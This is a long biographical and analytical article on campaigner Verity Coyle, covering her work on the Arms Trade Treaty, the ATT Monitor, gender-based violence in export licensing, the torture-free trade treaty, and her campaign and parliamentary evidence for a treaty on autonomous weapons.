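# Verity Coyle: from the Arms Trade Treaty to the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

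## Work on the Arms Trade Treaty, up to 2019

Verity Coyle is a human rights campaigner who specialises in arms control. From 2010 to 2013 Coyle worked at Amnesty International UK on the campaign for the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), the 2013 treaty that sets common rules for international transfers of conventional arms. Coyle later spoke for Amnesty's global headquarters on autonomous weapons, and is now deputy director for arms in the Crisis, Conflict and Arms division of Human Rights Watch.

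Most of the dates in Coyle's career come from *Verity Coyle*, a staff profile from the Stimson Center, the Washington research institute where Coyle was a fellow. The profile gives exact years for some posts and only the length of others. Human Rights Watch's *Verity Coyle* names the employers but gives no dates, so part of the timeline is inference.

| Post | Dates | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
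| Amnesty International UK | Ten years, including 2009–2013 | Length and the 2009–2013 work documented; an end between 2013 and 2016 inferred |
| Oxfam International, consultant | 2016–2017 | Documented |
| Control Arms, coordinator of the ATT Monitor | About 2018–2019 | Years of the two reports documented; start and end inferred |
| Stimson Center, non-resident fellow | About 2020–2021 | A project from January 2020 to February 2021 documented; the rest inferred |
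| Amnesty's International Secretariat, senior adviser | From about 2020 | Post documented; start inferred from its overlap with the fellowship |
| Human Rights Watch, deputy director | Current | Post documented, without a start date |

Amnesty appears twice because it has two layers. National sections, such as Amnesty International UK, have their own members and staff and lobby their own governments. The International Secretariat does research and advocacy worldwide and gives the sections policy guidance. It is separate from the UK section, although both have offices in London. The Secretariat and the sections did not always get on during the treaty campaign.

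Coyle's later work concerns autonomous weapons systems. Once activated, these systems select targets and apply force to them based on sensor data, without further human intervention. Campaigners call them "killer robots".

States have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN convention whose members decide by consensus, so one objecting state can block a decision. In the UN General Assembly, a large enough majority can adopt a text despite objections. The General Assembly adopted the ATT by vote after it had failed under a consensus rule. Coyle later cited the ATT as a precedent before the House of Lords.

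### What the treaty requires

The ATT does not ban any type of weapon or limit how many weapons a state may own or trade. For that reason SIPRI (2021), the Stockholm peace research institute, likened it to an export control regime rather than a disarmament treaty. It covers tanks, armoured combat vehicles, heavy artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. States that join must check where these arms are going and, in some cases, refuse to send them.

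Article 6 contains the absolute prohibitions. A state may not authorise a transfer if it would break an arms embargo or certain other international obligations, or if the state knows at the time that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Knowledge is a demanding standard, so the harder decisions tend to fall under Article 7.

Article 7 sets out a risk assessment for exports that Article 6 does not already forbid. The exporting state first assesses whether the arms would contribute to or undermine peace and security, and whether anyone could use them to commit or facilitate a serious violation of human rights law or international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). It then considers measures that might reduce the risk, such as a joint programme with the importing state. If an "overriding risk" remains, it must refuse the export.

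*Interpreting the Arms Trade Treaty* (2019), by the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, interprets an "overriding" risk as one that mitigating measures cannot substantially reduce or remove. It adds that once a state has found a clear or substantial risk of a serious violation, it is hard to imagine measures that would work. *The Arms Trade Treaty's Gender-Based Violence Risk Assessment* (2021), by the Stimson Center and the same clinic, came out of a project that Coyle led and uses a different test, under which a state must refuse a sale if the harm is more likely than not. An official who put the chance of abuse at one in three could license the sale under the 2021 wording, but would probably have to refuse it under the 2019 wording.

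Coyle came to specialise in Article 7(4) of the ATT. It obliges an exporting state to "take into account" the risk that someone will use the arms to commit or facilitate serious acts of gender-based violence, or serious violence against women and children. Gender-based violence is violence against a person because of their gender or sex, and men and boys can also be victims. The ATT was the first treaty to link gender-based violence explicitly to arms exports.

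However, the duty to refuse exports in Article 7(3) applies to the consequences in paragraph 1, and gender-based violence appears in paragraph 4. A government could read this as permission to note the risk and export anyway. The Harvard clinic argued that officials must assess gender-based violence under paragraph 1, because it is a serious human rights violation when state agents commit it or when the state fails to take adequate steps to prevent, investigate and punish it. This is a persuasive way to give the clause some effect, but it is the clinic's interpretation and is not explicit in the treaty.

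### The campaign and the vote, 2010 to 2013

In 2009 and 2010, before working on the treaty, Coyle led a team at Amnesty International UK on Myanmar's 2010 elections. Amnesty UK said at the time that Myanmar's government had attacked the rights needed for a meaningful election, with rules that in effect banned criticism of the government from campaign broadcasts.

The idea of an arms trade treaty was by then well over a decade old. An Amnesty article in HuffPost UK, *Amnesty Won't Allow Iran's Late Night Games to Derail Arms Trade Treaty*, credits one of Amnesty's arms experts with first proposing it. Amnesty, Oxfam and the International Action Network on Small Arms launched a public campaign in October 2003. According to Control Arms, the coalition that ran the campaign, only the governments of Costa Rica, Mali and Cambodia publicly backed a treaty that year.

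The UN conference that was supposed to settle the treaty's text opened in New York on 2 July 2012 and had until 27 July to reach agreement by consensus. Coyle described the run-up in *#armstreaty*, a blog post written on the eve of the talks. Coyle had worked with 150 young activists who lobbied Alistair Burt, the Foreign Office minister responsible for the treaty, and had ridden through London on a tank to deliver the campaign's message to the embassies of five countries whose positions could be crucial. Amnesty International UK and its coalition partners had hired the tank, and they also took a petition with more than 17,000 signatures to Downing Street. Coyle and a colleague, Olly Sprague, were to attend the New York talks for Amnesty UK.

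A dispute over Palestine's status at the UN used up the first day of the talks, Amnesty International UK (2012) reported from New York. By the halfway point the conference had settled very little. On 17 July, in Amnesty International UK's *Arms Trade Treaty: Can we do it Obama?*, Coyle identified the United States as the main problem. American negotiators wanted the treaty to say that any exporting state could let national security outweigh grave human rights concerns. Coyle objected that governments could then go on arming serious abusers.

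The conference president, Roberto Moritan of Argentina, produced a draft treaty on 24 July, three days before the deadline. More than 70 states asked to speak. Coyle's account of that session, in Amnesty International UK's *Arms Trade Treaty – It's time to tango*, shows that they still disagreed widely. The United States insisted that the treaty should exclude ammunition, while the Democratic Republic of Congo, Nigeria and the UK called its inclusion essential. China offered flexibility on references to human rights and humanitarian law in return for an explicit mention of non-interference with state sovereignty, and threatened to abandon consensus without one.

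On the last day the US delegation said it had not had time to get the draft approved in Washington. Other sceptical states followed, and the conference ended without a treaty. *An Arms Trade Treaty is coming. Not today, but it is coming* (Coyle, 2012) opened with "Bullies exist in every form of life unfortunately." It is an angry post by a campaigner who had just lost, which may have affected its account of American motives. Its analysis of procedure was sounder. More than 90 countries had signed a statement asking for the process to succeed as soon as possible, and Coyle pointed out that in the General Assembly the treaty's supporters would need a two-thirds majority rather than the agreement of all 193 states. Coyle also thought the delay might let campaigners improve the text.

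The General Assembly did eventually adopt the treaty, but later than the October session Coyle had looked to in her post. In November the Assembly voted, with 157 governments in favour, to hold one more negotiating conference in March 2013. That conference again required consensus, and this time Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it. The treaty's supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April 2013. Control Arms reports 154 votes in favour. *Great and Good Gather to Put Another Nail Into Unregulated Global Arms Trade*, an Amnesty article on HuffPost UK from that May, gives 155 and lists the same three states as the only votes against. The remaining members abstained or did not vote.

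The extra months after consensus failed in July 2012 gave the campaign a better text to put to the vote, although the failure had looked like a disaster to the people in the room. In Amnesty International UK's *Arms Trade Treaty history*, another Amnesty UK campaigner reported from the March talks that the final draft had clearer duties to refuse exports, a requirement for annual reports, and a procedure for amending the treaty by majority. The draft still only partly covered ammunition and parts.

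It is harder to say how much of this was Amnesty UK's doing. *Arms Trade Treaty Campaign Evaluation* (Smith, Tibbett and Coe, 2013) concluded that the section had played a leading role in keeping the British government to a strong position. It had done so mostly by cooperating with ministers, whom it trusted more than other campaign groups did, while keeping the threat of public criticism in reserve. That threat had some substance, since by Coyle's count over 12,000 people wrote to Burt in the last two days of the July conference.

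The evaluators spoke to 19 people, ten of whom were Amnesty UK staff or volunteers and so likely to view its work favourably. They also acknowledged that Amnesty UK had taken advantage of the government's existing support for a treaty. The evaluation covers Amnesty UK as a whole and does not name Coyle, so its praise cannot simply be applied to any one campaigner.

The evaluation's sharpest criticism concerns the relationship with the International Secretariat, where Coyle would later work. The two bodies had clashed over the speed and nature of the Secretariat's guidance, Amnesty's role in the Control Arms campaign, and the Secretariat's own approaches to the British government, and staff morale had suffered. The evaluators doubted that the wider coalition would have stayed together if political conditions had become unfavourable. They had asked the Secretariat for its account, but nobody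 was available.

The majority vote that adopted the treaty did not oblige any state to join it. On 3 June 2013, the first day it was open for signature, 67 states signed, according to the Arms Trade Treaty blog's *A Sign of the Times?* (2013). The treaty needed 50 ratifications to enter into force, which it did on 24 December 2014. It had 116 members by the end of 2024, according to Control Arms' *Activity Report* (2025), and 118 in 2026, according to Sharing4Good's *Launch of Arms TRACK*.

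### Control Arms and the ATT Monitor

Once the treaty was in force, the campaigners' work shifted from securing rules to checking whether governments followed them. After working as a consultant on Oxfam's displacement campaign in 2016 and 2017, Coyle coordinated research and policy at Control Arms and ran the ATT Monitor, which tracks how well states carry out the treaty. According to the Igarapé Institute's *ATT Monitor Report 2018* (2018), the project began in January 2015 with the support of six governments, including Ireland, Australia and the Netherlands.

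The Monitor relies largely on reports that governments submit under the treaty. Each member must submit an initial report on its laws and control system, update it when these change, and report its arms exports and imports each year by 31 May. The Monitor's researchers check who has filed, compare the transfer data, and follow new legislation. This helps them find missing reports and gaps in the information. However, the Monitor depends on what governments choose to disclose, and some of the governments whose reports it examines also fund it.

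Stimson's profile credits Coyle with leading and managing the 2018 and 2019 annual reports. She helped develop research methods, supported the outside authors, managed staff and raised money, so she was more a manager than an author. The ATT Monitor (2018) assessed states' annual reports on 2017 transfers that had arrived by the deadline and held the late ones over to the next year. It also looked at states that had not updated their initial reports. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, highlighted the finding that 73 percent of members had met the obligation to file an initial report, the most basic task in the treaty.

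A state can do the treaty's paperwork well and still export arms irresponsibly. Control Arms launched the 2018 report that August in Tokyo, at the yearly conference of the treaty's members. In its summary of the week, it complained that states also needed to deal directly with the transfers that were fuelling atrocities (Control Arms, 2018). Yemen was the obvious example. *Controlling weapons circulation in a postcolonial militarised world* (2018), an academic critique of the treaty, points to the UK, which championed and joined the ATT but kept exporting arms to Saudi Arabia and its coalition partners for use in the war in Yemen. The British case is awkward for the insider strategy of 2012. Amnesty UK had helped hold the government to strong rules on paper, and the UK then became a leading test of whether those rules would restrain states' exports.

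The ATT Monitor annual report came out in Geneva on 26 August 2019, the first day of that year's conference. The flyer for the event, Control Arms' *Launch of the ATT Monitor 2019 Annual Report* (2019), lists Coyle as a speaker for Control Arms, alongside Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center and officials from Latvia and Australia. Latvia held the conference presidency and had chosen gender and gender-based violence as the theme. By SIPRI's count, 86 of the 102 states then party to the treaty attended the conference.

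### The guide on gender-based violence

Control Arms had helped prepare for that theme in August 2018 by publishing *How to Use the Arms Trade Treaty to Address Gender-Based Violence*, a guide for the officials who decide on export licence applications. The Stimson profile presents the guide as a result of the specialism Coyle developed at Control Arms. UNODA (2018), the UN's disarmament office, described it as a Control Arms publication with contributions from civil society and international organisations. The guide is best treated as a collective work in which Coyle had a part.

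Control Arms and the Latvian government then ran a training course on this part of the treaty for officials from 12 Central and Eastern European countries. In CIVICUS's interview *Arms Controls*, two Control Arms staff members described it as the first ever on the subject for export officials. The Stimson profile also lists a regional training among Coyle's work, along with a factsheet on gender in the ATT that Control Arms and its partners produced.

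The guide gives indicators and sources for the Article 7 assessment, and the Harvard clinic wrote its 2019 paper to complement the guide. To see how the steps fit together, suppose a manufacturer applies for a licence to sell armoured vehicles to a foreign police force, and there are credible reports that guards in that country's prisons rape detainees.

The official begins with Article 6. If the official knows that the police will use the vehicles in crimes against humanity, for example, the official must refuse the application. If the reports are serious but do not establish that, the application moves to Article 7, and the official has to find out more about the buyer, the country and the vehicles.

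The 2021 questionnaire from Coyle's Stimson project lists questions for this stage that an official can send to embassies and other departments. They cover whether another government has refused to supply this police force and why, which unit will receive the vehicles, how common gender-based violence is in the country, what might keep victims from reporting it, and whether the state punishes it. The most important questions concern the link between the weapon and the harm, because a country can have very high rates of domestic violence that have little to do with armoured vehicles.

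Suppose the embassy replies that this force uses its vehicles to take detainees to the prisons in question. The clinic uses almost exactly this example to explain why an official should not dismiss the risk just because armoured vehicles are not used to commit rape. To "facilitate" means to make easier, and vehicles that deliver people to a place where such violations are happening make them easier. The guards are agents of the state, so on the clinic's reading the violence is also a serious human rights violation, and the case clearly falls within Article 7(1).

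The official must then look for ways to reduce the risk. The police force may have announced a programme to prevent abuse, which counts for something if evidence supports it, and the questionnaire advises checking official reports against other sources. If independent monitors now visit the prisons and the reports of rape have stopped, the official may reasonably approve the sale. If there is little evidence of the programme beyond press releases, the risk remains, and on the clinic's 2019 reading it is overriding and the state must refuse. An official who applies the "more likely than not" test has more room to approve the sale, so two conscientious officials could follow every step and reach different decisions.

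In practice, few officials seem to have considered Article 7(4) closely enough to disagree about it. For the 2021 paper, the Stimson Center and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School interviewed licensing officers from seven countries and received written accounts of the process from three more. They found that gender-based violence rarely got regular, separate and detailed consideration, even where the government strongly supported Article 7(4). Some officials equated it with domestic violence, or thought that only small arms posed a risk. Others assumed that a general human rights check would cover it, lacked the time to research it, or did not know what to ask. Ten countries is a small sample, but governments that agree to take part are probably among the more willing to apply the provision. Control Arms (2025) was still explaining to states how Article 7(4) fits with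 Articles 6 and 7, because the question kept coming up.

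## Senior adviser at Amnesty: policing equipment and autonomous weapons

Coyle joined Amnesty's International Secretariat in London sometime after the ATT Monitor published its August 2019 report. The earliest dated record of the job is from 2 November 2021, when Amnesty International Ireland (2021) quoted Coyle as Amnesty's Senior Advisor on Military, Security and Policing. Coyle had probably started well before then, since the job overlapped with the Stimson fellowship.

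Coyle was already campaigning on autonomous weapons in 2020. *Killer Robots and the Automation of War* (2020), from the Salisbury branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), advertised a webinar on 30 May with Coyle as a speaker from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. This coalition of non-governmental organisations, formed in October 2012 and now called Stop Killer Robots, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Amnesty International UK's *Stop Killer Robots Activism Toolkit* (2020) also listed Coyle under the coalition's name that August. Neither document mentioned a post at Amnesty.

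In September 2020 Coyle spoke for the coalition's UK branch at the online launch of a campaign aimed at universities. Students from 12 universities attended, according to Healy's *UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launches universities campaign*. The organisers wanted universities to pledge not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. Coyle argued that universities mattered because they train future leaders and do research that will shape the future. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British arms control group, raised the difficulty that research on object recognition can help develop driverless cars as well as weapons.

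According to the Stimson Center, Coyle's job at the International Secretariat covered the Arms Trade Treaty, the wider trade in conventional arms, inhumane weapons, the use and transfer of armed drones, and autonomous weapons and other emerging military technologies. The list does not include policing equipment, which took up much of Coyle's public work from 2022, but Coyle told a UK Parliament committee in April 2023 that the job covered "military, security and policing issues".

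Rasha Abdul Rahim had previously done most of this work. Forum on the Arms Trade's *Rasha Abdul Rahim* lists the same four arms subjects, in almost the same words, for her old post in Amnesty's arms control team. She kept responsibility for autonomous weapons after moving to Amnesty Tech, the organisation's technology programme, and sat on the coalition's steering committee. Coyle later sat on that committee too, so she probably took over autonomous weapons as part of the job. The handover seems to have happened between July 2020, when Abdul Rahim chaired a panel on the subject, and November 2021, when Coyle was speaking for Amnesty.

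The steering committee runs the coalition's finances, grants, staffing and membership, and guides its policy and strategy. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2022), the coalition had 174 member organisations in 66 countries by March 2021. Human Rights Watch, which later employed Coyle, coordinated the coalition until that month, when Article 36 took over.

### Amnesty's position before Coyle

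Amnesty had helped found the coalition. Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) dealt with police use, including machines that fire electric-shock darts or tear gas rather than bullets. Other coalition members had largely left this subject alone, and Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross had concentrated on the battlefield.

The briefing's first point was that the CCW covers armed conflict and its text excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Its members chose to leave these out when they reviewed its scope in 2001. A new CCW rule on autonomous weapons could therefore bind an army at war but leave the same country's police free to use the same machine on a crowd. Amnesty wanted the UN Human Rights Council to work on the problem as well.

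Amnesty also argued that a machine could not meet the standards that bind police officers. An officer is supposed to calm a confrontation if possible, refuse an unlawful order, and use no more force than the situation requires. Abdul Rahim, then in Geneva for the CCW talks, said in Amnesty International's *Ban killer robots before their use in policing puts lives at risk* that governments were overlooking this danger. Better AI could weaken the parts of Amnesty's argument that depend on what machines cannot do. The objection about accountability is stronger, because a court cannot punish a robot however well it performs.

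In 2015 Amnesty called for a ban on developing, transferring or using weapons that select and attack targets without "meaningful human control". The phrase came from the advocacy group Article 36 and had no agreed legal definition. Campaigners use it to mean that people understand what a system will target, and that they limit where, when and for how long it can use force.

Abdul Rahim was still making the case in August 2018, when she told Harris that weapons technology was "far outpacing international law" (*Ban killer robots to stop 'truly dystopian scenarios', say campaigners*). By then 26 states supported a total ban, according to Amnesty International Japan's *UN*, but France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the UK and the United States opposed binding prohibitions. When Coyle took over, Amnesty's policy was already settled and the diplomatic process was going badly.

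### "Escape the Scan"

On 2 November 2021, six weeks before a meeting that could have opened treaty negotiations, Amnesty and Stop Killer Robots released "Escape the Scan", an augmented-reality game that ran as a filter on Instagram and Facebook. It imitated facial recognition, movement sensors and an automated attack. Users moved to try to escape the scan before time ran out, and could try again if they failed. Stop Killer Robots (2021) explained that a real target would probably have no escape. The campaigners also put a large version in the Westfield shopping centre in Stratford, east London, for two weeks.

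Coyle, Amnesty's spokesperson for the launch, said in Amnesty International UK's *Killer robots*, "We are stumbling into a nightmare scenario". Coyle called letting machines make life-or-death decisions an assault on human dignity that would probably lead to devastating violations of human rights and the laws of war. Coyle also warned of "digital dehumanisation", campaigners' term for reducing people to data for a machine to process.

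The campaign was slightly inconsistent about how close the danger was. Coyle said the filter showed what killer robots "could soon be capable of", but Stop Killer Robots told journalists that a UN expert group had already reported their use in Libya in 2020, against fighters who were "hunted down and remotely engaged". That phrase alone does not show whether a person chose the targets.

The game led to a petition, Amnesty International's *Stop Killer Robots*, whose signatories asked governments to start negotiating a law that would ensure human control over the use of force and prohibit machines that target people. In *Towards a ban on killer robots*, Coyle's colleague Piasecka (2021) set out Amnesty's fuller position, which was that the law should ban systems that people cannot meaningfully control, ban all systems that use sensors to target humans, and regulate the rest.

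One example in the launch publicity, a drone swarm programmed to attack anything with body heat, would clearly fall under the ban. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles might be legal if its crew kept enough control over it. This demand is narrower than the slogan "stop killer robots" implies, and easier to defend to a government that already owns such guns.

The petition had gathered over 17,000 signatures by mid-December. It was partly aimed at the British government, which opposed new legal controls while insisting that it had no intention of developing weapons that operated without any human control.

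### The 2021 Review Conference

CCW members hold a Review Conference about every five years, which can order treaty negotiations to begin. Campaigners wanted the one in Geneva on 13–17 December 2021 to order negotiations on autonomous weapons. On its opening day, they handed over a placard representing the petition's signatures.

Their chances had already shrunk earlier that month, at a meeting of government experts. The experts considered a draft that would have given a new group a mandate to meet in 2022 and "negotiate an instrument". According to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference*, a small group of states that included the United States, the UK, India and Russia used the consensus rule to remove the substance of the draft on the last day. The experts made no recommendation and left the decision to the Review Conference.

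The same thing happened there. Acheson (2021) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 12* that by Thursday 16 December, closed-door talks had produced a compromise text that contained no negotiating mandate. On the final day the Russian delegation repeatedly said that its position had not changed, and other proposals also failed. Acheson's *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia* lists among them a reference to the harm done by cluster munitions and three days of talks on certain mines. Governments agreed only that the experts would meet for ten days in 2022 to consider proposals and work out possible measures, again by consensus.

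Arms Control Today's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* attributes the opposition to Russian and US plans to build such weapons into their forces, and to both countries' unwillingness to accept serious limits on them. The United States also argued that autonomous weapons might bring benefits such as greater precision. That may be true of some systems, but it is more relevant to what a treaty should say than to whether to negotiate one.

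Campaigners counted 68 states that wanted a legal instrument, and Stop Killer Robots wrote of "a clear majority". Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) puts the number of parties to the CCW at 125, so the 68 would have been just over half even if all of them belonged to it. The CCW decided by consensus, so the size of the majority made no difference.

Coyle responded in Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* that the CCW had "once again demonstrated its inability to make meaningful progress". Coyle called on committed states to lead a process outside it, as governments had done for landmines and cluster munitions. In 2012, after consensus had failed on the Arms Trade Treaty, Coyle had looked to the UN General Assembly. The treaties Coyle cited in 2021 were instead negotiated among willing states, so others could not block them.

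The obvious drawback of that approach is that the states developing the weapons can stay away. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaty. Supporters answer that such treaties can make a weapon disreputable even among states that stay out. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could also cover the police, an advantage for Amnesty that Coyle's short statement did not mention. She later argued before Parliament that military weapons tend to reach police forces.

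Overton (2026) wrote in November 2026, in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare*, that governments had still not agreed binding rules.

### The torture-free trade treaty

Coyle's other main campaign concerned weapons and restraints that police and prison officers already use. International law bans torture everywhere, but no global treaty controls the trade in this equipment. The president of the Center for Victims of Torture told IPS (*NGOs Campaign for a Torture-Free UN Trade Treaty*, 2023) that more than 500 companies in 58 countries were making or selling goods used for torture.

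The EU, Argentina and Mongolia launched the Alliance for Torture-Free Trade in 2017, and about 60 states joined. In 2019 the General Assembly began to examine whether common standards were feasible. A May 2022 report by a group of government experts put forward two options, a binding treaty or non-binding standards.

Amnesty, Harvard Law School's human rights clinic and the Omega Research Foundation, a British group that tracks the trade in police equipment, then described the treaty they wanted. Amnesty International's *Essential Elements of a Torture-Free Trade Treaty* (2022), published that September, proposes two lists. The first contains "inherently abusive" equipment, such as spiked batons, thumb cuffs and electric-shock belts that a guard can trigger while a prisoner wears them. This equipment has no practical use except torture or other ill-treatment, and states would ban its production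 and trade.

The second list contains ordinary police equipment that officers can misuse, including handcuffs, pepper spray, tear gas and rubber bullets. States could still export these goods, but they would first have to assess the risk of torture or ill-treatment and obtain a certificate identifying the end user. This part resembles the Arms Trade Treaty, which has no equivalent of the first list.

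The second list, of controlled equipment, matters at least as much as the first. Amnesty International UK's *Torture and our right to protest* reports that Chilean police blinded Gustavo Gatica, a 22-year-old student, in both eyes with rubber-coated metal pellets during protests in Santiago in November 2019. Rubber bullets are on the controlled list, so a ban on obvious torture devices would not have protected him, but a risk assessment might have if the exporting state had taken it seriously.

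The Arms Trade Treaty names broad categories and leaves each state to draw up its own detailed list, which can produce inconsistencies. The paper instead proposes shared lists in annexes that members could update as new products appear. It leaves out firearms, which other treaties cover, and does not explore execution equipment in depth, suggesting that states could deal with it in an optional protocol.

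Human Rights Watch's biography of Coyle mentions the torture-free trade campaign but does not describe Coyle's role in it. Press coverage shows Coyle as a spokesperson who was also closely involved in the lobbying. On 20 January 2023, more than 30 organisations met in London and signed the Shoreditch Declaration, which called for the treaty and endorsed both lists. Coyle, whom Amnesty International Ireland (2023) called a law and policy adviser, said states had ignored the trade for too long and let companies profit from "human pain and misery".

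The next month Coyle explained the strategy to IPS. Coyle considered the General Assembly the logical forum because it had started the process in 2019 and now had the experts' recommendations. It also decides by vote, unlike the CCW. Amnesty had presented its analysis of the experts' report to the Alliance in June 2022 and was meeting EU officials regularly, expecting that a resolution would ask for a mandate to negotiate. Amnesty's national sections were about to start lobbying their own governments.

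In a June 2023 interview for *Momentum builds for legally binding treaty to ensure torture-free trade* (Taylor, 2023), Coyle expected the proposed torture-free trade treaty to be easier to agree than the Arms Trade Treaty, partly because torture is already illegal and partly because governments value instruments of torture less than they value conventional weapons.

Two lawyers in the same article were less confident. Andrew Clapham, a professor of international law in Geneva, expected trouble over execution equipment, and over goods such as tear gas, where an exporter has to judge the state that wants to buy them. Raj Bhala, a trade lawyer, asked how states could ban a hammer or a bamboo staff, and worried that buyers would resell goods to torturers.

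The 2022 paper addresses some of these objections. It covers only goods used exclusively or almost exclusively for force by police or prison officers, which excludes hammers, and its end-user certificates are meant to discourage resale. Clapham's point about judging the buyer is harder to answer, as Britain's arms sales to Saudi Arabia under the Arms Trade Treaty had already shown.

Coyle expected agreement to be easier, but she has not yet been proved right. The campaign has grown, and Amnesty International (2025) counted over 80 organisations in the network in August 2025, but they were still trying to persuade states to negotiate. Late that year, the campaign's supporters organised an event at the UN to discuss what they might do in 2026 to help bring about a treaty, according to a concept note from CELS (2025), an Argentine human rights group.

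## Evidence to the UK Parliament, 2022 and 2023

Coyle's fullest explanations of what a treaty on autonomous weapons should contain come from two appearances at Westminster. On 7 September 2022, Coyle gave a prepared statement to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, an informal group of MPs and peers. On 27 April 2023, Coyle gave evidence to a formal inquiry by the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, to which the government later replied. Peers questioned Coyle and two academics for about an hour and a half, and some of the peers disagreed with the campaign.

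### One drone, two configurations

Coyle's 2022 statement appears in Big Innovation Centre's *Artificial Intelligence, National Security & Defence* (2022), the published record of the group's meeting. Coyle asked the group to think about a process rather than a type of machine. In this process, sensors collect information, a computer checks it against a target profile (a description of what the system should strike), and a match triggers force. The person who switches the system on may limit the area, duration and types of target, but does not set the exact time and place of the strike.

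Coyle illustrated this with the Predator, an American armed drone. Normally a human pilot flies it remotely, looks at a possible target through its camera, sometimes checks other data, and decides whether to strike. A computer could instead control the drone, analyse the camera footage, identify a target and launch the strike. The drone is an autonomous weapons system only in the second case, although the aircraft and missile are the same in both.

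A treaty based on this definition could not simply list hardware, as the Arms Trade Treaty does. Coyle added that the process might be spread across several connected machines. Manufacturers could not easily evade such a definition by renaming a product, but it would be hard to enforce because inspectors could not tell from a parked drone how its owner configured it in combat.

Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, gave the same meeting a reason armies might move from the first configuration to the second. Russia and other adversaries have worked hard on electronic warfare, which can make it very difficult to control a drone at long range, but a drone that chooses its own targets does not need a control link.

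Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford philosopher who spoke at both sessions, wanted states to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons before deciding what to ban. Her team had found twelve definitions from states and international bodies, some of which required a machine to have intentions. She told the Lords that some states had set the threshold for autonomy cynically high, which left them free to build these weapons without calling them autonomous. She saw the main problem as AI systems' ability to learn and adapt. Coyle's definition does not require a system to learn, so it also covers much older and simpler weapons.

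### The proposed treaty

Coyle's proposal had the three parts that Amnesty had set out in 2021. The first was a ban on systems that target people, which Coyle put more firmly in the second session. In 2022 Coyle described it as a ban on systems that select and target human beings "without meaningful human control", which might permit such systems under close human supervision. Coyle called for a "complete ban" when giving evidence to the Lords in 2023.

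Coyle also gave the Lords examples of systems that people cannot meaningfully control, the second group to be banned. Her examples, recorded in the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), included systems that use machine learning to change their own mission-critical settings, and systems with target profiles, operating areas or activation periods too broad for anyone to predict the outcome.

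Everything else would remain legal but come with duties. Coyle said certain missile defence systems, for instance, would need frequent testing and oversight, narrow profiles of military objects, and limits on where and for how long they operate.

Coyle also objected to non-lethal systems, telling the Lords that automated surveillance and a swarm that immobilised people could be highly oppressive. But in 2022 Taddeo had called only lethal systems morally impermissible and saw room for compromise on non-lethal ones. By April 2023 Taddeo was "not dogmatically against these weapons" and willing to discuss conditions.

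Coyle also repeated Amnesty's argument about what machines cannot do and predicted that they would never be able to read people's intentions or judge whether force is proportionate. That prediction could prove wrong, which makes it a risky basis for a permanent ban.

Daniel Clarke of Rebellion Defence, a company that develops military AI, was more hopeful at the 2022 meeting. He contrasted British bombers in the Second World War, which hit cities almost indiscriminately, with modern guided weapons, which do far less unintended damage. His main example was the Tomahawk cruise missile, which guides itself in the last phase of its flight. But people choose a Tomahawk's target before launch, so the example shows that automated guidance can spare civilians, not that letting a machine decide whom to attack would do the same.

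### "Context-appropriate human involvement"

In June 2022 the British government had announced that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. Coyle told the parliamentary group that the announcement was significant but the phrase was too vague. It left out two things that Coyle said states widely recognised as necessary for control: limits on how long and over what area a system operates, and an understanding of what will trigger its target profile, including false positives. Coyle urged the parliamentarians to ask ministers why these were missing, and whether the UK would accept machines that identify people and automatically fire on them.

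Coyle raised the wording again with the Lords, objecting to "involvement" where campaigners wanted "control". The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) later defined human involvement as the many points in a system's life at which qualified people use their judgement to influence, direct or limit its behaviour. Some of those people may be far from the battlefield. A designer's decision made years earlier would count as involvement, even though the designer could not know who would be in the street when the weapon was switched on.

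The parliamentary group recommended an internationally agreed definition and British leadership on standards, but not the treaty Coyle had called for. It also suggested that responsibly developed autonomous weapons could give the UK an advantage over its rivals.

### The Kargu-2 and the Phalanx

At the Lords session, Lord Grocott asked what a killer robot was and whether anyone could name one in operation. Coyle described the process of sensing, matching and applying force, but said no deployed weapon yet combined these steps. When Grocott asked for an example that came close, Coyle named the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone with autonomous functions that an operator can turn on or off.

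Taddeo went further, saying that armed forces had already deployed autonomous weapons, although it was less clear whether they had used them in fully autonomous mode. Alexander Blanchard of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, said a UN report had identified the Kargu-2 as the first autonomous weapon used, but that nobody could be sure which mode it was in at the time. Blanchard added that manufacturers tend to advertise a system as fully autonomous because it helps sales, then back away from the claim when it brings bad publicity.

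Coyle was more careful here than Stop Killer Robots had been about Libya in 2021, but the answer did not fit Coyle's own definition. Lord Hamilton of Epsom noticed this at once. He described the Phalanx, a Royal Navy ship gun system that engages incoming missiles and aircraft without human intervention, as an autonomous weapon already in use and asked whether Coyle would scrap it.

Coyle responded by describing the treaty proposal, and said a ban on targeting human beings concerned "a different use of weaponry". Hamilton pointed out that an attacking aircraft would have a human being in it. Coyle replied that missile control systems already operated under international humanitarian law. The chair, Lord Lisvane, took this to mean that Coyle would ban the Phalanx, and Coyle answered, "If it is targeting humans, yes."

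A few questions later Coyle returned to the subject and said, "I misspoke." The Phalanx works within a defined time and space, people can switch it on and off, and it does not learn or change its own settings. It would therefore come under the treaty's duties, not a ban.

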